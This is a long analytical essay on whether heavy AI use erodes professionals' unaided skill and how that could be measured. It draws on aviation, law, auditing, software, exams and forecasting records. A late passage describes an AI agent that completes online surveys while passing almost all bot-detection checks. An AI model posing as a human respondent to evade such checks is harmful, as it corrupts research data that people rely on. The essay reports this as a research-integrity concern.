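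More detailed analysis can find such technique. Halldale reports that at one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots began using a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot during the approach, although their landings did not necessarily count as bad. Ebbatson combined four measures of speed, position and control movements into a formula that agreed with examiners' ratings about 90% of the time. But rating every pilot as good would have been right about three-quarters of the time, and the formula was tested on the same pilots used to create it. The data also came from a simulator, and Ebbatson left open whether the method would work on real flights, where wind, traffic and aircraft weight vary.

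Monitoring can also change what pilots do. Halldale describes a survey of just over 20 airlines by the firm International Development of Technology. One comment from respondents was that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear the software will flag them. If the less confident pilots leave the autopilot on, the recorded manual flying will come mainly from the better ones, and average skill will look higher than it is.

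Privacy rules limit what outsiders can learn. Under a template policy in ARGUS's *FOQA Research Brief 2025* (2023), an airline may share anonymous data with regulators and researchers, but needs the consent of the individuals concerned to share data that identify particular flights. Anonymous data could show a decline in an airline's average, but not whether its existing pilots had become worse or whether less practiced pilots had joined. Even among airlines, 30% said in the same survey that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand.

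## Error records in law, auditing and software

Pilots and doctors sometimes work with the automation switched off, which lets researchers see what they can do alone. In law, auditing and software, errors are usually counted after the work is finished, often without a record of how much of it AI did. The count therefore reflects the combined performance of the people, the AI and any automated checks.

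Suppose that AI drafts a firm's documents, employees review them, and clients later notice some of the errors that the reviewers missed. The figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents produced | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Drafts in which AI makes an error | 10% | 2% |
| Share of those errors that reviewers miss | 20% | 60% |
| Documents sent out with an error | 20 | 24 |
| Share of those that clients notice | 50% | 90% |
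| Recorded errors | 10 | 22 |

The true error rate falls from 2% to 1.2% because the AI has improved. The number of recorded errors more than doubles because the firm produces more documents and clients notice more of the errors. The reviewers now miss three times as large a share of the AI's errors, either because they have become worse at checking or because the remaining errors are harder to spot, but neither figure shows this.

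### Invented citations in court filings

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and people cite them in court without checking that they exist. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. He objected less to the original mistake than to the lawyers failing to check the cases and then defending them when challenged.

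Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The earlier totals below come from the database and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

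| Date | Total cases | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 4.6 |

A running total cannot show a decline in new cases. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, though the recent figures may still rise. If the quarters refer to the dates of court decisions, these 1,390 cases leave 944 from before 2026. The database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so about 250 of those 944 must have been added later.

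Nobody knows what share of invented citations the database includes. For one to be included, an opponent or judge has to notice it, the court has to discuss it in more than a passing reference, and Charlotin has to find the decision. With a few exceptions, he includes only cases in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A British tracker also counts suspected cases, so its total, which reached 100 in October 2026, isn't directly comparable with his (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

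Citation-checking tools, such as Charlotin's automated checker and the free ones from the nonprofit Free Law Project, could move the count either way. It will rise if judges and opponents use them, and fall if lawyers use them before filing. eDiscovery Today doubts that detection explains the growth in 2025, because better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a reasonable argument that the growth was real, but wider use of AI could have caused it without any change in skill.

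The database also has no denominator, because nobody counts the filings people prepare with AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of filings prepared with AI had doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026, the fall from 462 cases to 376 would mean the rate per filing dropped by about 59%.

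Even an exact rate would measure failures to check, not the ability to do legal research. A lawyer who has forgotten how to research a question will not appear in the database if their tool is accurate, but an excellent researcher who skips a check might. Charlotin attributes the recent decline mainly to better AI. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves; these people may never have had a lawyer's skills. The database records who used the AI, so researchers could exclude people who represented themselves. But the researchers would still miss real cases cited in support of a bad argument and have no baseline from before generative AI.

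### Audit inspections

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are reliable, and regulators later inspect a sample of their audits. These inspections began long before ChatGPT. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reports the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still be correct in these cases. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, says that the 312 audits in the latest reports on the six largest firms led to only one corrected set of accounts.

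The table compares figures for the four largest US firms (the Big Four), the six largest British firms and an international survey of regulators. The US figures come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The British figures come from the *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) by Britain's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The international figures come from Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

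| Inspection year (British cycle) | US Big Four: insufficient evidence | Six largest British firms: more than limited improvements needed | International survey: at least one finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (2021/22) | 16% | 26% | – |
| 2022 (2022/23) | 26% | 24% | 26% |
| 2023 (2023/24) | 26% | 26% | – |
| 2024 (2024/25) | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| 2025 (2025/26) | 8% | 17% | 35% |

The definitions differ, so the trends matter more than the levels. Since 2022 the US rate has fallen by more than two-thirds and the international rate has risen by a third, even though the international survey covers the same big networks of firms. Audits may really have improved in the United States and worsened elsewhere, but regulators may also have become more or less strict.

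CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the latest US fall at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator has become more lenient. The government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board, and firms can privately challenge findings before publication. Canadian Accountant reports that the regulator also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff. There is no direct evidence that anyone suppressed findings. EY, one of the firms, credits its $1 billion investment in technology and talent. If EY is right, the fall shows that its auditors perform better with assistance, but is little evidence of how well they would perform without it.

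The samples are too small to show a modest change. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, or 256 in all. With another sample of that size, a rise from 8% would be reliably detectable only if the rate reached about 16%:

**standard error of the change = √[(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ 256] = 2.9 percentage points**

**smallest detectable change = 2.8 × 2.9 = about 8 percentage points**

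In Britain, 79% of the 116 audits that the FRC inspected in 2025/26 needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. With samples of this size, the smallest detectable change between two years is about 15 percentage points. Both regulators also choose audits largely by risk, so a change in how they choose could change the results. This is less of a concern in Britain, because the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the largest firms in 2025/26 and found no significant difference in quality.

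The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest British audit firms formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality, which limits what inspectors can learn about AI's effects. Firms that monitored the tools mainly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing. The FRC gathered this evidence in 2024, and firms may have improved since. Its 2026 review says some firms now use generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, though inspectors saw only limited use in the past year. The FRC plans to examine how the largest firms control and monitor such tools.

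That limited use makes the British results so far a fair baseline for generative AI, but not for automation in general, since auditors already use software to match evidence and pick out unusual transactions. The findings about judgment may be the most useful part of the record. In 2025/26 the FRC found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment (a fall in the value of assets such as factories). The most common problem was auditors' failure to properly evaluate and challenge the company's assumptions. If auditors leave more of that thinking to AI, such findings might become more common, or AI might supply the challenges for them.

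### Software failures

Software companies release changes constantly and usually find out quickly when one breaks something. The change failure rate is the share of releases that fail and need repair. Software teams usually record this rate for their own releases, so it leaves out flaws nobody notices, such as a security hole that no attacker has found.

The best-known survey comes from DORA, a Google research program that has questioned software teams for more than a decade. Its results are hard to compare over time because its measures have changed. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, DORA added the rework rate in 2024 because the change failure rate did not fit well with its other measures. The rework rate is the share of releases that are unplanned fixes for problems in live software. TechTarget reports that DORA's 2025 survey, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, had about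 5,000 respondents and measured outcomes differently from the previous one.

A later DORA report, on the financial return from AI, describes more failures among teams that adopt it. According to a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by about half (1.6 ÷ 3.42 = 0.47), yet the post reports that AI adoption goes with more coding tasks per team. The two figures therefore probably come from different samples or calculations, and neither is a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

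In the same report's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. A small rise like that can mean many more failures when output also grows. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled as its engineers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If a company went from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 and its failure rate rose as in the model, monthly failures would rise from 50 to 120. At a constant 5%, they would still double to 100, even if no one became less skilled.

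The *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* from DX, a company that sells tools to software teams, finds that many organizations' change failure rates now swing by 3 percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Chance could explain some of this. For a team that makes 200 changes a quarter and has a true failure rate of 4%, the difference between two quarters has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance alone would produce a swing of 3 points or more about one time in eight.

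Rates can also recover for reasons that have little to do with human skill. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzes more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. The success rate for the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were running more checks each time. Better AI, more automated testing or more careful engineers could produce that result. In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who had used AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, but that weakness might never show up in a company's failure rate if its AI also finds and fixes errors.

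### Licensing exams

Licensing exams in medicine, law and accountancy measure unaided skill more directly than error records do. Candidates usually take them under supervision and without AI, and the results don't depend on anyone noticing errors in daily work. The samples are also large enough to detect small changes. If 45,000 people take a US bar exam (the licensing exam for lawyers) in each of two years, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 45,000), or about 0.02 standard deviations, before any linking error.

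But most people take these exams once, at the start of their careers. Falling scores could show that new lawyers had failed to acquire a skill, but not that experienced ones had lost it. Candidates also study intensively beforehand, so the exams measure what they know on exam day, which may be more than they remember a year later.

The mix of candidates also changes. If more people apply to law school during a weak job market, schools can be more selective, and bar exam scores may rise three years later. Pass rates measure trends less reliably than average scores because the pass mark can change. Several US states have lowered their bar exam pass marks since 2020. In January 2022, the pass mark for the first part of the US medical licensing exam rose, and successful candidates stopped receiving numerical scores. The pass rate fell that year, almost all of which preceded ChatGPT's release.

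The exams are also changing. The US accountancy exam took a new form in January 2024, and some states began using a new bar exam in July 2026. Supervised exams aren't always secure, either. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, based in Britain, decided to end most remote exams in March 2026 because cheating had become too hard to prevent.

### Testing professionals again

Periodic recertification exams are better suited to detecting deskilling because they test practicing professionals who have earlier scores. Comparing people with their own earlier scores also makes a small change easier to detect. Suppose doctors' scores on two comparable exams have a correlation of 0.7. The standard deviation of the change is then √[2 × (1 − 0.7)], or 0.77, times that of the scores. Detecting an average fall of 0.2 SD would take about 120 doctors tested twice, compared with about 390 in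 each of two separate groups. Researchers would still need to compare doctors who use AI more with those who use it less, since knowledge can fade or go out of date for other reasons.

Few professions have such exams. Lawyers and accountants generally keep their licenses by completing hours of further training, which shows attendance rather than skill. Many American medical specialists must pass further assessments, but the American Board of Internal Medicine offers its supervised exam only every ten years. These exams also test mainly knowledge and reasoning, so they would miss a decline in a practical skill such as colonoscopy.

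Since 2022 the board's doctors have been able to answer 30 online questions every quarter, over a five-year cycle, instead of taking the supervised exam. The online format produces results much sooner and follows the same people, but they answer unsupervised and may look things up, so their scores may partly measure assisted performance. Because doctors choose between the formats, average scores on the supervised exam could also rise without any doctor improving, if those who rely most on looking things up prefer the online questions.

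## The accuracy and calibration of expert forecasts

Most questions on exams and skills surveys have known answers, but much professional judgment concerns things nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient will recover or a country will enter a recession. Records of forecasts measure this kind of judgment fairly directly, because forecasters state a probability beforehand and researchers can later compare it with the outcome.

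### Scoring a forecast

One forecast reveals little about calibration. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain may have judged the odds correctly even if the day stays dry. Over many forecasts, events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster whose 70% predictions come true only 60% of the time is overconfident.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose that someone makes ten forecasts:

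| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

**Brier score = [3 × (0.8 − 1)² + 2 × (0.8 − 0)² + 1 × (0.2 − 1)² + 4 × (0.2 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = 0.22**

Statisticians split the score into three parts:

**Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

- Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower figure is better. The 80% forecasts were 20 points too high and the 20% forecasts were exactly right, which gives 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02.
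- Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Four of the ten events happened, or 40%, while the shares in the two groups were 60% and 20%. That gives 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04.
- Uncertainty depends only on the events. With 40% of them happening, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before. Someone who had said 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.24, because their forecasts would have had no resolution. People who lost the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones could therefore stay well calibrated by keeping their forecasts close to the average frequency of the events.

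### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that events a forecaster calls 70% likely really happen 65% of the time. The observed share has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of forecasts at that level. For the 5-point gap to equal 2.8 standard errors:

**n = 2.8² × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.05² = about 700**

Showing that calibration had worsened by 5 percentage points since before AI would take about 1,400 forecasts in each period, because the share of forecasts that came true would be uncertain in both. These numbers are for a single level of probability, so a forecaster who spread forecasts evenly over ten levels would need ten times as many.

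The forecasts must also concern separate events. If 30 economists each give a 70% chance to the same recession, their forecasts can be checked against only one outcome.

### The existing records

In forecasting tournaments, people predict events such as elections and are scored once the results are known. The largest early tournament, which US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, had thousands of participants and hundreds of questions. Over three years, participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The best performers became known as superforecasters.

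Metaculus, a website founded in 2015, runs tournaments and combines its users' forecasts into a crowd forecast. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, analyzed 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The crowd was well calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.084. Even with hundreds of questions, only a fairly large change in accuracy would be detectable. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, comparing 500 questions from before AI with 500 from after could reliably detect only a change of about 0.027 or more, which is nearly a third of the crowd's score.

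Economists have much longer records. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968 and asks every quarter for the probability that growth or inflation will fall within given ranges. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors from 1982 to 2022. One to two years ahead, squared errors were two to four times as large as the stated uncertainty implied, which makes a typical error about 1.4 to 2 times as large. Less than a year ahead, forecasters were, if anything, too cautious. The estimates are imprecise, and for inflation the apparent overconfidence could be due to chance. The Irish Times (2024) describes another study of the same survey, which covered 16,559 forecasts and found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time.

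The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey since 1999 and asks participants about their methods every five years. The 41 institutions that replied in late 2023 based more than three-quarters of their probability forecasts essentially on judgment, compared with about 40% of their single-figure forecasts (ECB, 2024). The probability forecasts are therefore the better place to look for a decline in judgment.

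Doctors' calibration has no comparable series, because hospitals rarely ask doctors to record how sure they are, but researchers have tested it in separate experiments. In one from 2013, led by Ashley Meyer, 118 US physicians diagnosed four written cases. They were right 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Repeating the experiment with similar doctors and the same cases would allow a comparison with the years before AI, but nobody does so regularly.

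| Record | Period | Size | Calibration | Record of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence tournament | Three years from 2011 | Thousands of people, hundreds of questions | About 3 points overconfident | Predates chatbots |
| Metaculus | Since 2015 | 568 questions in Spiro's analysis | Crowd well calibrated | None in Spiro's data |
| US Survey of Professional Forecasters | Since 1968 | 32 forecasters in the third quarter of 2026 | Overconfident more than a year ahead, especially on growth | None in the published results |
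| ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters | Since 1999 | 41 institutions in the 2023 methods survey | Earlier research mostly found overconfidence | Broad question in 2023 |
| Experiments with doctors | One-off | 118 doctors in the 2013 example | Confidence barely fell on hard cases | Predates chatbots |

The ECB's question about AI is too broad to measure forecasters' exposure to it. More than 70% of respondents said they did not consistently use new methods such as AI, machine learning, big data and web scraping. An economist who asked a chatbot to check an inflation forecast might not count that as using a new method. If the ECB keeps to its usual schedule, it will next ask about methods in 2028.

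Even a better survey question might not get accurate answers. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks but used it on 47%. If forecasters misjudge their own habits in the same way, a survey would underestimate how often they use AI.

### When copying AI improves the score

When a forecaster consults AI, their score measures assisted performance. Until recently, copying AI would usually have made a good forecaster's score worse. The best of the three language models Spiro tested had a Brier score of 0.161 (lower is better), almost twice the crowd's. But those were older models, and each answered from a short description of the question.

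Metaculus now pits teams of professional forecasters against teams of AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where a negative number means the bots did worse:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
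| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer comparison between ten professionals and the ten leading bots ended in a statistical tie. An ordinary forecaster could therefore improve their score a great deal by copying a leading bot, without learning anything. Suppose someone has a Brier score of 0.18 before using AI (lower is better). After two years of copying a bot, their recorded score is 0.12, but without the bot it would now be 0.21. The public record would show a large improvement even though their unaided forecasting had become worse.

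The score could also improve because AI helps people think. The 2026 review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when it was instructed to be overconfident. The experiment didn't establish why the forecasts improved.

The best forecasters are an exception for now. Four of the ten professionals in the summer tournament did better than every individual bot, so their scores would probably fall if they deferred to one. A decline in their scores would therefore be better evidence of eroded judgment than a change in everyone else's. But top scorers in one tournament also tend to do worse in the next, because some of their success was luck.

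A purely human standard is also becoming harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters on a benchmark the institute runs. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that AI systems tied to market prices follow the market when it overreacts to news, while superforecasters can keep their forecasts steady. But the company also recommends combining AI with superforecasters, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If superforecasters take that advice, future studies will partly compare AI with people using AI.

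### Changing panels and harder questions

Scores can also change because different people are forecasting. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 37 participants, and its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32. If the weakest forecasters tend to leave, average accuracy will rise even if nobody improves. Following the same people avoids this problem but leaves even fewer forecasters to study.

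Scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions. Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions whose answers the language models had probably seen in training. The crowd's Brier score worsened from 0.084 to 0.100 because the excluded questions had been easier, although its forecasts on the remaining questions were the same. If a platform began to ask harder questions after 2022, its scores would appear to show a decline in judgment.

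The accuracy of economic forecasts depends partly on how predictable the economy is. Three-quarters of the ECB's survey respondents said their accuracy had noticeably worsened since 2020, a period that included the pandemic, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a surge in inflation. A comparison of errors before and after ChatGPT's release would mostly measure these shocks. Comparing forecasters who use AI more and less in the same quarter would remove much of their effect, but there is no published record of how much each forecaster uses AI.

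### Are forecasts becoming more alike?

If many people copy similar AI systems, their forecasts should become more similar. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading language models make highly correlated predictions. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

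Growing similarity would do harm even if each forecaster stayed equally accurate, because averaging works by letting separate errors cancel out. If forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r*, then:

**number of independent forecasters that n forecasters are worth = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]**

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent forecasters. If AI raised the correlation to 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 1.8.

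Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what language models would have predicted, but they also moved toward the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After adjusting for that, the crowd had closed an extra 2.3% of the gap between its forecast and the models', a shift that chance could easily explain. The study could reliably detect only shifts of about 6% or more.

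This was an early and indirect test. The later forecasts dated from around February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on chatbots, and the models Spiro used came out afterward. Spiro also found no narrowing in the spread of the crowd's forecasts, but that comparison was between different questions, so it would not show whether individual forecasters had begun to agree more on the same question.

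The US survey is better suited to that test because it publishes individual forecasts under anonymous codes. But with 32 forecasters, the standard deviation of their forecasts has a standard error of about 13% of its value, so comparing two quarters could reliably detect only a fall of about 40% or more. Averaging several years would help, though economists also agree more when the economy is calm.

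Sharing AI's particular mistakes would be stronger evidence that forecasters copied it, but this similarity can also arise without copying. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd already tended to be too high or too low on the same types of question as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models had learned these biases from human writing. The correlation was −0.28 afterward, but with so few topics the change could easily be due to chance.

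To tell copying from shared bias, researchers would need to know what AI predicted when each person made a forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes close by publishing expert, crowd and AI forecasts together, along with the AI systems' reasoning. However, the forecasts have different dates, and the expert figures cover only six events. The expert figures are also medians, which hide how much individual experts agree. Even clear evidence of copying would show only that people rely on AI, since they might still forecast well without it.

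### Does AI make people overestimate themselves?

Experiments can test self-assessment more directly because researchers know who used AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants solved 13.0 on average but thought they had solved 16.5. Of the participants, 59% described relying on ChatGPT heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

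This looks like overconfidence caused by AI, but the paper's second study had a comparison group that worked without AI. The researchers also offered participants more pay for accurate estimates.

| Group | People | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The groups with and without AI overestimated themselves by almost exactly the same amount, even though AI improved people's answers. AI also did not make people noticeably worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In comparisons of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers excluded many more people from the group without AI, mainly for finishing too fast, so the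 groups may not be fully comparable.

In both studies, people who said they understood AI technology well overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were only about 0.2, but they give little reason to expect that experience with AI alone will correct the overestimation.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI affects calibration. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and all five groups underestimated on average. People who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated by 0.53 questions and those without AI by 0.93, but the differences between the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people making diagnostic decisions were best calibrated when they worked unaided. *A Scoping Review of the Negative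 Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also finds small to moderate declines in the accuracy of people's judgments when they routinely hand work to AI, though it draws on many kinds of study and focuses on harms.

These experiments mostly compare people over a single session, so they don't show whether someone's calibration without AI gets worse after years of using it. A long forecasting record would need to show this.

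### Accepting wrong advice

The evidence is clearer on automation bias. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

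The radiologists did not read the same cases without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made alone. A 2023 trial by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues did include a group working without AI. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that AI was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of those working alone reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using AI.

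Neither experiment measures a loss of skill. The consultants were randomly assigned, so those given AI would presumably have done as well as the others if they had worked without it. Researchers could detect a decline only by repeating such tests with equally persuasive AI mistakes, which will be difficult as AI improves and its remaining errors become harder to spot.

Forecasting platforms could provide some of this evidence without researchers having to plant mistakes. Once questions resolve, researchers can pick out those on which AI was confidently wrong and check whether people moved toward its forecast after seeing it. The platform would have to record what AI predicted at the time, who saw that forecast and what each person had predicted before seeing it.

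## Measurements that do not yet exist

The most useful missing measurement is a yearly unaided test of the same adults, linked to a record of how each uses AI. It would show who had lost a skill, when the loss began and what they had been using AI for. Other gaps would be cheaper to fill, and since 2025 several medical societies and expert groups have proposed ways to do so.

### Testing the same adults every year

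An interviewer would supervise each test, as in the Survey of Adult Skills. The questions could cover reading, numeracy, writing and finding mistakes in a text. Participants would also report how often they use AI for each kind of task, and whether they ask it for answers or explanations. If participants agreed, AI companies could supply their usage logs.

Suppose that AI costs each affected person 0.2 SD, and that it affects 60% of heavy users and 10% of light users. The two groups' averages would then differ by 0.1 SD. If researchers tested everyone only once, they would need:

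**people in each group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = about 1,570**

A baseline test reduces this number, because most differences between people existed before the study began. If scores on the first and last tests have a correlation of 0.8, the first test accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the last. Only the other 36% obscures the effect of AI:

**people in each group = 1,570 × (1 − 0.8²) = about 565**

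The baseline would also show whether heavy users were already behind at the start, which PISA can't do.

#### Dropout and practice

If a tenth of the participants leave each year, 59% remain after five years. To finish with 565 people in each group, the study would have to start with about 960 per group. Paying all 1,920 participants $100 each, as the United States did in the Survey of Adult Skills, would cost $192,000 in the first year, and the interviewers would probably cost more.

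Starting with more people does not help if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 40% of heavy users leave after losing an average of 0.2 SD, while those who stay have lost 0.05 SD. The true average loss is 0.11 SD, but the final test would show only 0.05 SD. Researchers can check whether people's scores were already falling before they left, but not whether a decline began after their last test, so it may be worth paying people more to stay.

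People also tend to do better when they take a similar test again. If heavy and light AI users gain equally from this practice, comparing the two groups cancels out the gain. Using new questions each year would reduce the gain, and the comparison would also cancel out most of the linking error that new questions introduce. Testing some new people each year would show how large the practice effect was.

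#### Finding people who don't use AI

People who don't use AI are becoming harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, cites research that found 30% of US workers using general-purpose AI in December 2024 and 46% by mid-2025. People who avoid AI may also differ from users in age, work or interests. Comparing heavy users with light users is more practical, but it will underestimate the loss of skill if light users lose some too.

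A more serious difficulty is that people choose how much to use AI, and heavy users' skills might have declined even without it. Yearly tests help by showing the order of events. If a person's scores began to fall two years before their AI use rose, AI did not start the decline.

Random assignment would give a firmer answer. Few people would give up AI for years at a researcher's request, but researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to use it less. If the payments reduced the share of heavy users by 30 percentage points, a 0.1 SD difference between heavy and light use would shrink to 0.03 SD between the paid and unpaid groups. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people in each group (565 ÷ 0.3²), even with the baseline test.

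No organization seems to have begun such a study. Lydia Liu of ETS, a large US testing organization, argues in *Skill Rot and Skill Augmentation* (2026) that only rigorous measurement can distinguish a decaying skill from a changing one, but she doesn't describe a program of tests. The OECD (2026) asks governments to monitor changing demand for skills and AI's impact on employment, but neither measure would reveal a loss of skill at working without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that little research has followed people over long periods and that methods for detecting society-wide effects are lacking.

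#### Why an online test would not be enough

An online test would be much cheaper, but some answers might come from AI. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys as a person might. The agent passed 99.8% of data-quality checks, which included logic puzzles and questions designed to detect machines.

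Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this doesn't show real surveys are contaminated, because an agent would also have to join a survey company's panel and go unnoticed while the company tracked its identity, device and past answers. They add that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody else can check the result. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

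Prolific also funded a study of how often this happens, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The company's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In an earlier check, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders have not been able to test the detector. The AI systems in the earlier check were also mostly ordinary chatbots, which may be easier to catch than an agent built to avoid detection.

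For a skills test, the more likely problem is a real participant who secretly asks a chatbot for the answers. According to the review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use of language models approaches one-third in text-heavy online piecework. The review describes browser-based cognitive tests as an emerging weak point and supervised settings as less risky.

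A little cheating could hide the loss the study was designed to detect. If 10% of heavy users consulted AI during the test and scored 1 SD higher as a result, their group's average would rise by 0.1 SD, enough to offset the entire loss. Heavy users are probably also the most likely to cheat, so comparing the groups would not remove the problem.

### Switching AI off in randomly chosen sessions

Professions could measure unaided skill by scheduling some ordinary work without AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a team of doctors and airline safety staff, suggests that doctors do a minimum number of cases unaided and that hospitals use the results as a benchmark. It also suggests unannounced breaks from AI. Medicine has few precedents for such regular measurement, but the paper cites Britain's diabetic eye screening program, which routinely tests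 how accurately its staff grade images.

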